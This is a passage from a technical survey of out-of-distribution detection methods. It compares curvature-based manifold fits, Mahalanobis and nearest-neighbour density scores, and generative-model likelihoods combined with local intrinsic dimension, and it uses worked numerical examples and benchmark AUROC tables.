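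The number of neighbours needed is a tighter constraint than memory. Each neighbour gives one equation per normal direction, so a fit without further assumptions needs at least 465 neighbours. That is almost a whole class in CIFAR-100, so the patch would hardly be local. The fit would also have estimation errors, including bias in the curvature.

Fitting a sphere needs far fewer numbers. *Efficient Manifold and Subspace Approximations with Spherelets* (2017) replaces the flat patches of local PCA with pieces of spheres. A d-dimensional sphere is determined by a flat space of d + 1 dimensions, a centre and a radius. With the same 512 features and d = 30, a sphere needs about 16,400 numbers, only slightly more than a flat patch needs. When the manifold is far from flat, the spheres approximate it with lower error than local PCA and far fewer pieces.

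Spheres also don't extend to infinity. A sphere fitted to points on the circle is the circle itself, and it gives (1, 2) the correct distance of 1.24. But where the data are nearly flat, the fitted sphere is large and can still reach far from the data. A sphere of radius 10 fitted to a short patch has a far side 20 away from any of the data, and an input there would get a score of 0.

Unlike a sphere, many surfaces bend more in some directions than in others. On a cylinder, for example, the correct quadratic term is zero along the axis and positive around it, so a single radius cannot match both. The theory behind spherelets therefore guarantees large savings only if the curvature is strong enough and there are not too many regions where it varies a lot with direction.

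*Classification via local manifold approximation* (2019) classifies an input by fitting a sphere to its nearest training points in each class and choosing the class whose sphere is closest. This is the curved counterpart of Vincent and Bengio's classifier and could become an OOD detector in the same way, but the paper tests only classification.

The word "submanifold" in the title of an OOD paper does not imply a curvature correction. *Characterizing Submanifold Region for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses it for flat local patches. *sMOOD* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, PAKDD 2025) presents another submanifold-based detector.

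### One curved surface from quadratic equations

One can also describe a whole curved surface by the equations its points satisfy, instead of joining many patches. For example, the unit circle is the set of points where x² + y² − 1 = 0. A flat space found by PCA can be described similarly, using one linear equation per normal direction to set the offset in that direction to zero.

In *Quadric Hypersurface Intersection for Manifold Learning in Feature Space*, Pavutnitskiy, Klochkov and colleagues (2022) replace the linear equations with quadratic ones. A quadric is the set of points where a quadratic polynomial is zero. In the plane, quadrics include ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. They model the data as the intersection of several quadrics, all fitted once to the whole training set. Each quadric usually removes one dimension, so 100 quadrics in a 512-dimensional feature space leave a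 surface of 412 dimensions. Quadratic equations can describe closed surfaces, such as spheres, and surfaces made of several separate pieces.

With m features, each polynomial has (m² + 3m)/2 + 1 coefficients, which is 131,841 for 512 features and about 2.1 million for 2,048. The number grows with the square of m, so the method suits feature spaces with hundreds of dimensions rather than raw images with many thousands.

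### Measuring the distance to a quadric

Computing the exact distance from a point to a quadric takes a lot of computation. The polynomial's absolute value |f(z)| is easy to compute but is a poor substitute, because multiplying f by 10 changes it without changing the quadric. Dividing |f(z)| by the length of the gradient ∇f removes this dependence on scale, but the result is infinite wherever the gradient is zero, such as at the centre of a circle.

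Pavutnitskiy and colleagues use a second-order distance from earlier work by Taubin. The idea is to ask how far one must move from z before f could possibly reach zero. A step of length s changes f by at most s‖∇f(z)‖ + s²‖A‖, where A is the matrix of the quadratic coefficients and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The smallest step that could bring f to zero therefore solves

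|f(z)| − s‖∇f(z)‖ − s²‖A‖ = 0.

Writing h for half the length of the gradient, the positive solution is

s = (√(h² + |f(z)|·‖A‖) − h) / ‖A‖.

No step shorter than s can reach the quadric, so s never exceeds the true distance. For the circle, f is x² + y² − 1 and ‖A‖ is √2. At (1, 2), f is 4 and h is √5, so s is 0.73, while the true distance is 1.24.

| Input | True distance | Value of \|f\| | \|f\| divided by gradient length | Second-order distance |
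|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0) | 0.03 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.84 |
| (1, 2) | 1.24 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The formula is very accurate close to the circle. Further out, it underestimates the distance because it assumes the worst case, in which the quadratic part of f helps bring f to zero. On the way from (1, 2) to the circle, the quadratic part instead pushes f away from zero. The formula also gives 0 at every point of the missing arc, since those points satisfy the equation.

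To fit the quadrics, Pavutnitskiy and colleagues minimise the sum of these distances over all training points and all quadrics. They add a penalty that keeps the quadrics distinct, because otherwise a polynomial that is zero everywhere would fit perfectly. A few bad training points have limited influence on the fit, because each contributes no more than its true distance and the distances are not squared. If the data are rotated or shifted, the fitted surface moves with them. A simpler fit, which minimises the squared values of f and is closely related to kernel PCA with a quadratic kernel, does not have this property.

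An input's OOD score is its second-order distance averaged over the quadrics. The fitted surface lies inside every quadric, so this average never exceeds the input's true distance from the surface. An input with a high score must therefore be far from the surface, though one with a low score may be far from it too.

### Detecting bad photographs in face recognition

Pavutnitskiy and colleagues tested the score on a network that turns a photograph of a face into 512 features. They fitted 100 quadrics to the features of about 6 million photographs from the MS1M dataset, which took 72 hours on two graphics processors. The OOD inputs were 235 photographs in which a person could not recognise a unique face, such as pictures of people in hockey helmets, and 235 anime faces. The ID inputs came from six face datasets and outnumbered the OOD inputs by about 99 to 1.

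The baselines were PCA with 170 dimensions, a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around the training data), kernel PCA with a different kernel, and the length of the feature vector. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Simple fit" refers to quadrics fitted by minimising squared values of f.

| ID dataset | Quadrics | Quadrics, simple fit | PCA | One-class SVM | Feature length | Kernel PCA |
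|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS1M | 97 | 95 | 89 | 71 | 75 | 66 |
| MegaFace | 89 | 87 | 81 | 76 | 74 | 73 |
| VGGFace2 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 83 | 75 | 70 |
| FFHQ | 93 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 72 | 71 |
| CPLFW | 93 | 91 | 81 | 82 | 75 | 67 |
| CALFW | 98 | 95 | 88 | 84 | 70 | 71 |

The quadrics came first on every dataset, 3 to 12 points ahead of PCA. The MS1M result is the weakest evidence because the quadrics were fitted to photographs from that dataset. Tuning does not explain the lead, since the AUROC on any one dataset varied by at most one point between 50, 100 and 200 quadrics, and no PCA dimension tested came close to the quadrics on most of the datasets.

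Two of the baselines were at a disadvantage. The one-class SVM was trained on 80,000 photographs because it was too slow for the full data, and kernel PCA was approximated with 300 random features.

The benefit of the quadrics was much smaller in a practical test. They used each detector to discard suspicious photographs, about 1% of the total for most detectors, and measured how often the system matched two photographs of the same person despite a large set of distracting faces. The rate rose from 61% to 67% with the quadrics and to 65% with PCA. It also rose to 67% with the feature length, whose AUROC was about 20 points lower than the quadrics'.

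### How much data the quadrics need

The quadrics lost their advantage when fitted to less data. Pavutnitskiy and colleagues fitted 30 quadrics to the same 80,000 photographs as the one-class SVM, and the AUROC fell to between 73% and 82%. The quadrics scored lower than the one-class SVM on four of the six datasets, and lower than PCA, which was fitted to the full data, on all six.

This may be because a quadric has 131,841 coefficients and there are only 80,000 training points. Each point imposes one linear equation on the coefficients, so at least 51,841 linearly independent quadrics pass exactly through every point. A fit can choose 30 of these and have no training error, while new ID photographs lie far from the fitted surface.

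The usual OOD benchmarks have too few training images for this method. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and even 80,000 were too few for 512 features. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million, but with 2,048 features each quadric has 2.1 million coefficients. PCA could first reduce the number of features, but it might remove the directions in which OOD inputs stand out.

### Mean curvature as a sign of the boundary

*A Mean Curvature Approach to Boundary Detection* (Levada, 2026) uses curvature to find data points at the edge of a dataset or between its clusters. For each point, the method computes the covariance matrix Σ of its nearest neighbours. It then builds a matrix H from the squares and pairwise products of the entries of Σ's eigenvectors, as a stand-in for the second fundamental form. The point's score is the trace of HHᵀΣ. The method labels the highest-scoring points, for example the top 25%, as boundary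 points.

Levada acknowledges that a high score can come from curvature, sparse data or both. In one test, Levada drew 400 points from a round normal distribution in the plane. A plane has no curvature, but the scores were low in the dense centre and high at the sparse rim.

In a later paper on faster computation, Levada proves an identity that lets us work out how much sparsity matters: HHᵀ = ½QQᵀ + ½I, where Q contains the squared entries of the eigenvectors and I is the identity matrix. The ½I term contributes half the neighbourhood's total variance to the score. The ½QQᵀ term contributes between zero and the same amount, because the rows and columns of Q each add up to 1. So the score always lies between half the total variance and all of it, and it mostly measures how spread out the neighbours are.

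A covariance matrix also cannot identify a bend. On a curved patch, the normal coordinate depends on the square of the tangential coordinate, but covariance measures only how the coordinates themselves vary together. Bending and noise both add some variance in the normal directions, so that variance alone does not show that the patch is curved.

Rotating the data can change the score. If the neighbours lie on a line in the direction (1, 1) with variance v, the formula gives a score of v, but if the line runs in the direction (1, −1), the score is v/2. Both lines have zero curvature, and rotating a dataset never changes its true curvature. This example contradicts Levada's description of the score as coordinate-free.

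On one set of 9,298 handwritten digits with 256 features, the faster method took 12 seconds, while the original took 47 minutes. Across 40 datasets, the median rank correlation between the fast and original scores was 0.985. This correlation does not measure how closely the fast scores match the true curvature.

Neither paper's experiments test OOD detection. Levada evaluates the original score on boundary points and clustering. Removing the top 25% of points before clustering raised the average silhouette coefficient, a measure of how well separated the clusters are, from 0.193 to 0.288. But the 0.288 excludes the removed points, and discarding outlying points tends to raise this measure anyway. The paper on faster computation names anomaly detection as a possible use.

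The two versions would behave very differently as OOD scores. The original measures the neighbours' offsets from the point itself, so the total variance is the average squared distance to the neighbours. The score would work much like an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. The faster version measures offsets from the neighbours' average, so two new inputs with the same neighbours would get the same score, even if one were ten times as far away. An accurate estimate of mean curvature would have a similar problem, because curvature describes a place on the manifold, not an input's distance from it.

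### Has anyone isolated the gain from curvature?

A controlled test of the quadratic term would compare the same detector with and without it, keeping the features, neighbours and limit ρ fixed. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test for OOD detection. The spherelets work compares curved with flat patches, but measures how well they approximate a manifold. Park and colleagues test OOD detection, but they use loss curvature.

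The face-recognition experiment comes closest. PCA and the simple fit of the quadrics both minimise squared errors, and the simple fit's AUROC was about 6 points higher on average over the six datasets. Using the second-order distance and the more robust fit added another 2 points. Some of the 6 points probably come from curvature, but the quadrics also have 13 million coefficients, while the PCA directions have about 87,000 numbers. PCA also used one flat space for all faces, and many local flat patches might have done as well as the quadrics without any quadratic term. The kernel PCA baseline, which also fits a curved surface, had the lowest average AUROC, although this may be because its approximation was rough.

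Theory also gives reason to doubt that the gain will always be large. Aamari and Levrard show that, with n training points on a d-dimensional manifold, the best achievable error in locating the manifold shrinks like n^(−2/d) if it is only smooth enough for flat patches, and like n^(−3/d) if it is smooth enough for a quadratic fit to help. Ignoring constants, with 5,000 points the quadratic fit reduces the error by a factor of 5,000 on a curve, but only by a factor of about 1.3 on a 30-dimensional manifold (from 0.57 to 0.43).

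A quick way to check whether a curvature correction is worth trying on a given dataset is to plot the tangent residuals of held-out ID inputs against their tangential distance from the anchor. If curvature causes the misfit, the residuals should grow with the square of that distance. If the tangent space is merely tilted, they grow in proportion to the distance, and if the cause is noise of constant size, they do not grow.

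## The density view: flagging inputs where training data are rare

In the density view, "in-distribution" is literally a statement about probability. Detectors based on this view estimate the probability density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low.

Density can flag OOD inputs that distance misses, as in the example of the circle with a missing arc. An input in the gap lies on the circle, so its distance from the circle is zero. The density of the training data is zero both in the gap and off the circle, so a perfect density estimate would flag both kinds of OOD input.

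There is also an argument from Bayes' rule, which Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use to justify their detector. If a share ε of inputs is OOD, the probability that an input with features z is ID is

(1 − ε)·p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)·p_in(z) + ε·p_out(z)].

If the density of OOD inputs, p_out, is the same everywhere, the probability that z is ID rises with p_in(z), and no detector can beat a threshold on the density of the ID data. Sun and colleagues make the slightly weaker assumption that OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the high-density region of the ID data. The argument depends on whether a uniform distribution is a sensible guess for OOD inputs.

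### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class c as a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

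The log-density of class c at z is −½ times this distance plus a constant. The constant is the same for every class because the classes share Σ, so a low score means a high density under the best-fitting class.

Lee and colleagues motivate the model by noting that if the features were normal with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the form that the classifier outputs. But outputs of that form do not imply that the features are normal, and the features of each class failed a normality test that Sun and colleagues ran. The score still works reasonably well. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC was 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the classifier's highest probability.

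Writing the distance along the eigenvectors of Σ shows its connection with tangent spaces. If y_i is the offset from the mean along the i-th eigenvector and λ_i is the variance there, the squared distance is the sum of y_i²/λ_i. An offset therefore counts for more in directions where the training data hardly vary, which are roughly the normal directions when the data lie near a flat surface. The squared tangent residual is a similar sum of squared offsets, with weight 0 for tangent directions and 1 for normal directions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, write both scores as the same kind of distance with different matrices.

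Mahalanobis distance is thus a soft version of the tangent residual that doesn't require choosing a dimension d. The six training vectors from the earlier local PCA example have variances of 1.33, 0.33 and 0.0033 along the three axes.

| Input | Tangent residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, 0), within the patch | 0 | 2.4 |
| (0, 0, 0.6), above the patch | 0.6 | 108 |
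| (100, 0, 0), far along the patch | 0 | 7,500 |

The soft weights detect the distant input that the residual misses, but the mean and variance are fitted to the whole dataset. If the data are spread evenly around the unit circle, the mean is the origin and the variance is 0.5 in every direction. Points on the circle then score 2, while the empty centre scores 0, as if it were the most typical input. A local tangent space avoids this error.

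In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested which feature directions matter for detection by splitting the 512 directions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. On SVHN, the 503 low-variance directions alone reached an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly above the 93.92% for all directions, while the top nine reached 88.09%. The top nine were far better for classifying CIFAR-10 images, with 94.1% accuracy compared with 20.5% for the rest. A single normal distribution fitted without class labels detected SVHN just as well as the original score. Mahalanobis distance therefore worked much like a PCA residual in this experiment.

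### Subtracting a global distance

Images from new classes can behave differently from images of house numbers. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The OOD inputs were clearly further away only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the two sets had similar distances, which added noise to the total distance. This is also a problem for tangent residuals, which discard the high-variance directions and keep the others.

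Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more normal distribution to all the training features together, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and subtract its squared distance:

S(x) = min over c of [D_c(z) − D₀(z)].

Here D_c is the squared distance to class c, and D₀ is the squared distance to the global distribution. Apart from a constant and a factor of ½, the expression is the logarithm of the ratio of two densities.

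Suppose two equally common classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance of the combined data is 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

| Input | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), at a class mean | 0 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 9 |
| (3, 5), off to one side | 25 | −0.9 |

The input at (3, 5) is five standard deviations from the data but has the same relative score as a class mean. The classes don't differ along the second axis, so the two distances cancel there. The relative distance detects inputs between known classes by excluding most of what a tangent residual measures.

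The subtraction raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a benchmark of genetic sequences. But it lowered the AUROC from 94.4% to 93.1% for a large pretrained network that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

### Normalising the features first

Another problem is that the lengths of feature vectors don't fit the Gaussian model. In many dimensions, normally distributed vectors around a given mean all have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that lengths in a strong ImageNet classifier varied far more, both within and between classes. Short vectors got low OOD scores whether they came from ID or OOD images. Plain black images tend to produce short vectors, so Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept them as ID.

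The fix is to divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same with each test input's feature vector. This lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% for this classifier, and lowered the average over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9%.

*MahaVar*, by Kim and Yoon (2026), builds on the normalised version. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An OOD input tends to be fairly far from every class, and its distances vary less. Kim and Yoon add this variance to the score and report better AUROC and FPR95 than earlier Mahalanobis detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

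### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

One can also estimate density without assuming normal distributions. Let r_k be the distance from z to its k-th nearest training vector. A ball of radius r_k around z then holds k of the n training vectors, so the density in m dimensions is roughly

k / (n·V·r_k^m),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A large r_k means a low density, and Sun and colleagues use r_k itself as the OOD score. They prove that, with density estimated in this way and OOD inputs spread evenly outside the high-density region, a threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability of being ID.

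This score detects the missing arc. With 1,000 training points spread evenly over the rest of the circle and k = 10, r_k is about 0.03 on the covered part, 0.05 at the edges of the gap and 0.52 in the middle of it. A larger k reduces the relative contrast. With k = 100, these values are 0.26, 0.52 and 0.75.

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues chose k = 1,000, nearly the number of images in a class. Using a random 1% of the training images with k = 10 worked just as well, with an average FPR95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7%. The detector therefore measured density very coarsely and could miss a gap in the training data much narrower than the spread of a class.

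On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets, including SVHN, where its FPR95 was 9.2% against 28.0%. Its average was worse because it did very badly on two sets of scene photographs.

Sun and colleagues also scale every feature vector to length 1. In one ImageNet experiment, leaving this step out raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points. ID vectors are often longer than OOD vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

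### COMBOOD: adding the two distances

Since the two distances fail on different inputs, it makes sense to combine them. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, do this with different features for each part. The nearest-neighbour part uses normalised features from the layer before the output. The Mahalanobis part uses only the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer of the network, which restores some of the information about magnitude that normalising removes. With the sign turned so that higher means more likely OOD, and leaving out a constant, the score is

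S(x) = √m·log r_k + ½D²,

where m is the number of features and D is the Mahalanobis distance, computed after adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix.

The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| ID set and type of OOD | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
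| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet, near | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, far | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

The ImageNet rows use an older grouping of the test sets, which counts iNaturalist as near-OOD. COMBOOD improves on the nearest-neighbour distance in five of the six rows, mostly by small margins, and does worse on near-OOD for CIFAR-100. The larger gain on far-OOD for CIFAR-100 varies by test set. AUROC rose from 84.2% to 97.7% on SVHN but fell from 82.4% to 77.7% on MNIST, because the Mahalanobis part reached only 60.4% there.

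Rajasekaran and colleagues say they avoided weights because a user would have to choose them ad hoc, but the factor √m acts as a weight. For 512 features, COMBOOD multiplies the logarithm by √512, or about 23, while the density formula above implies a factor of 512. They acknowledge that they did not use data to decide how to combine the parts.

### Likelihoods from generative models

A generative model can estimate the density of whole images without a classifier. In a flow-based model, an invertible function f turns an image x into a vector of the same size, and training makes these vectors follow a standard normal distribution p_z as closely as possible. The log-density of the image is then

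log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of f. The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a high density, when it should have given them a low one. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

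| Training set | ID test images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model assigned an SVHN image about 2^3,300 times the density of a CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted, so outliers did not cause the gap. Averaging five models did not remove the effect, and two other types of generative model also showed it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

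Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result with log-density curvature. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-density is approximately

½ Tr[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)],

where H contains the second derivatives of the log-density at that mean, and each Σ is the covariance of a dataset. For a simplified version of their model, they showed that the relevant second derivatives are negative. The pixel values of SVHN have roughly the same mean as those of CIFAR-10 but less variance, so the difference comes out positive and SVHN gets the higher likelihood. As this predicts, moving the pixels of an image towards grey raised its likelihood. A later explanation relies instead on the low local intrinsic dimension of simple images.

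### The typical-set reply

Data can be rare even where their density is highest. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in many dimensions the volume can matter more. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, where the density is e^1,536 times that at a typical sample. But almost every sample has a length between 53 and 58, close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Samples practically never fall near the origin because the volume there is so small. An input at the origin would therefore be very unusual despite having the highest density.

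In 2019, Nalisnick and three of the same colleagues proposed flagging an input if its log-density is unusually high or low for the training distribution. Inputs with ordinary log-densities form the typical set. On this view, SVHN images are suspicious because their log-densities are too high.

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, explain why testing for typicality is not enough. In a flow-based model, the test can compare the length of the latent vector f(x) with √m, where m is the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) passes because it has exactly the right length, even though only one coordinate is nonzero. In 3,072 dimensions, an input could be 55 standard deviations out in one coordinate and still pass. The density of f(x) doesn't help either, because it also depends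 only on length. Rejecting such a vector requires some reason to treat that coordinate differently from the others.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Imperfect models could explain the failures so far, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the true density need not rank anomalies correctly. They assume that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how one records it. With unlimited data, a detector should therefore give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. A detector based on density can give a different answer, because the density falls wherever the change spreads points apart and rises wherever it brings them together.

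Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Recording x² or x⁴ instead would lose no information.

| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.9 | Density at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.62 | 5.6 |

The input at 0.3 is less likely than the other in the first row and more likely in the last. Le Lan and Dinh prove that this problem is general. For any strictly positive density on a convex space, some change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so neither density scores nor typicality tests can distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

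Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the coordinates people ordinarily use, rather than contrived ones, are somewhat arbitrary, since camera settings, image processing and downsampling all change them. The experiments on SVHN support this. Mahalanobis distance, a density score computed on a classifier's features, detected SVHN well, while pixel density was usually higher for SVHN than for in-distribution images.

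The argument assumes that the density is above zero everywhere. If the density in the missing arc is exactly zero, it stays zero in every coordinate system, so density can still identify inputs in an empty gap. The argument also doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' definition of OOD, which refers to the probability of regions instead of the density at points. It undermines only the ranking of inputs whose densities are all positive. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even slight random noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere.

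Dividing the density by a second, background density gives a score that doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind, although refitting its normal distributions after a non-linear change would give different results. Choosing the background amounts to guessing where OOD inputs will fall. Using the density alone is equivalent to choosing a uniform background, which is the assumption behind the argument from Bayes' rule. That choice still depends on the coordinates, since a distribution that is uniform in one coordinate system may not be uniform in another.

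### Tangent residuals depend on the coordinates too

Suppose the training data lie along the first axis in three dimensions, with a standard deviation of 5 along it and 0.1 in each of the other two directions. Input A is 0.3 away from the axis in the second direction, and input B is 0.2 away in the third. These distances are their tangent residuals, so A looks more suspicious. If the third coordinate is measured in millimetres instead of centimetres, B's residual becomes 2 and the order reverses. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the two offsets stay at 9 and 4, because the variance changes along with the unit. The tangent residual is therefore more sensitive to the choice of units than the density score.

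Classifier features have no natural units either. Multiplying a feature in the last layer by 10 and dividing the weights that use it by 10 leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged but changes the tangent residuals. Enough stretching would make PCA select a noise direction as a tangent direction. Nearest-neighbour distances also depend on the units. Standardising each feature removes this dependence, but rotating the features and then stretching them, or transforming them non-linearly, can still change both measures.

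Whether a point lies exactly on the manifold does not depend on the coordinates. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates maps the manifold to a new one, and only points on the original land on the new one. The change may bend a flat manifold, which makes a curvature correction necessary. But real data are noisy, so a detector needs a threshold for how far a point can be from the manifold, and that distance depends on the coordinates.

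## Combining density with local geometry in generative models

A flow-based model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images, but it never generates a house number. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that both can be true because how often a model generates images from a region depends on the region's probability mass (density times volume), and a region that is thin in many directions can have a very high density but almost no mass. On this view, density is misleading without knowledge of the local shape, which a trained generative model already encodes.

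### Dense regions with little mass

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions that are far apart in three dimensions. Suppose the ID distribution has 99% of the mass and a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third, so it is shaped like a thin disc. The OOD distribution has the remaining 1% and a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two, so it is shaped like a needle. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is 2 on the disc and 1 on the needle.

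| | ID disc | OOD needle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability mass | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Density at the centre | 63 | 635 |
| Volume (mass divided by density) | 0.016 | 0.000016 |

The centre of the needle is about ten times as dense as the centre of the disc, so a density detector would rank it as more typical of the training data. But the needle has a thousandth of the disc's volume, and only one sample in 100 comes from it.

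If σ is the large standard deviation and ε the small one, the volume is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^LID, so each lost dimension divides the volume by σ/ε. If a set of simple images has ten fewer dimensions than the training data and σ/ε is 100, its volume is 10²⁰ times smaller. Even if its density were a billion times higher, the model would generate such an image only about once in 100 billion samples.

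This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. CIFAR-10 images have a higher intrinsic dimension than SVHN images, so they occupy a larger volume. If a model trained on SVHN gave them a high density over that volume, it would often generate them, and it doesn't. The argument doesn't explain why the excess density falls on SVHN images in particular. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with earlier findings that flows mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share.

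To test whether the model simply fits its training data badly, one experiment replaced the ID test images with images the model had generated, which follow its distribution by construction. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, using the likelihood to distinguish these images from MNIST digits gave an AUROC of 0.0%, meaning that nearly every digit had a higher density than the model's own samples. Combining the likelihood with LID raised the AUROC to 99.9%.

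### Estimating the dimension from a trained model

Local PCA can estimate local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a training point, but an OOD input has no training points nearby. Kamkari and colleagues therefore compute LID from the generative model.

A flow generates an image by running its invertible function in reverse, from latent vector to image. The singular values of the reverse function's derivative matrix measure how far the image moves when the latent vector moves in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Near a thin surface, most of these values are almost zero. The estimated LID is the number of singular values above a threshold τ.

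A diffusion model instead provides the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Close to the surface, this density rises steeply towards the surface and hardly changes along it, so score vectors point along normal directions. The method makes many slightly noisy copies of the input, computes the score at each one and uses the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix. The number of singular values above τ estimates the dimension of the normal space, and subtracting it from the dimension of the image space gives the LID. The matrix needs more columns than the image has coordinates, so a CIFAR-sized image takes more than 3,072 evaluations of the network.

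Kamkari and colleagues choose τ without OOD data, by matching the average LID of 80 training images to the average from local PCA. For telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN with a flow, this method gave an AUROC of 93.6%, compared with 73.0% for a fixed τ of 10⁻¹⁰.

The estimates of local intrinsic dimension (LID) were correct on artificial data of 50 to 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space, but these data were made by copying coordinates, so the surfaces were flat. On real images, the diffusion estimate differs greatly from those of established methods. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that detection still works because it needs only the ranking of images by LID.

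### The two-threshold rule

The detector accepts an input only if its log-density and its LID are both high enough. The model places little probability mass around an input if the density there is low, or if the density is high but the LID is low. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the in-distribution dataset first in each pair. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| ID and OOD sets | Flow, density only | Flow, both | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, both |
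|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 7.3 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.3 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 39.1 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 50.4 |

The rule fixes the worst failures of density but barely helps on near-OOD pairs. This would be expected if CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have similar intrinsic dimensions.

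These AUROC values somewhat overstate detection performance. The method uses two thresholds and has no single score to rank inputs by, so Kamkari and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate. Finding the best pairs requires knowing which inputs are OOD. A user without OOD examples could set each threshold to reject 2.5% of ID inputs, for a total false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

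Neither density nor low LID is enough alone. With the flow, low LID detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.6% when CIFAR-10 was ID, but scored 1.4% when the roles were reversed. Density had the opposite pattern. On all four dataset pairs where each was also tested separately, the combination did exactly as well as the better of the two. Combining them therefore removes the need to know in advance whether the OOD inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

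### Density along a surface and distance from it

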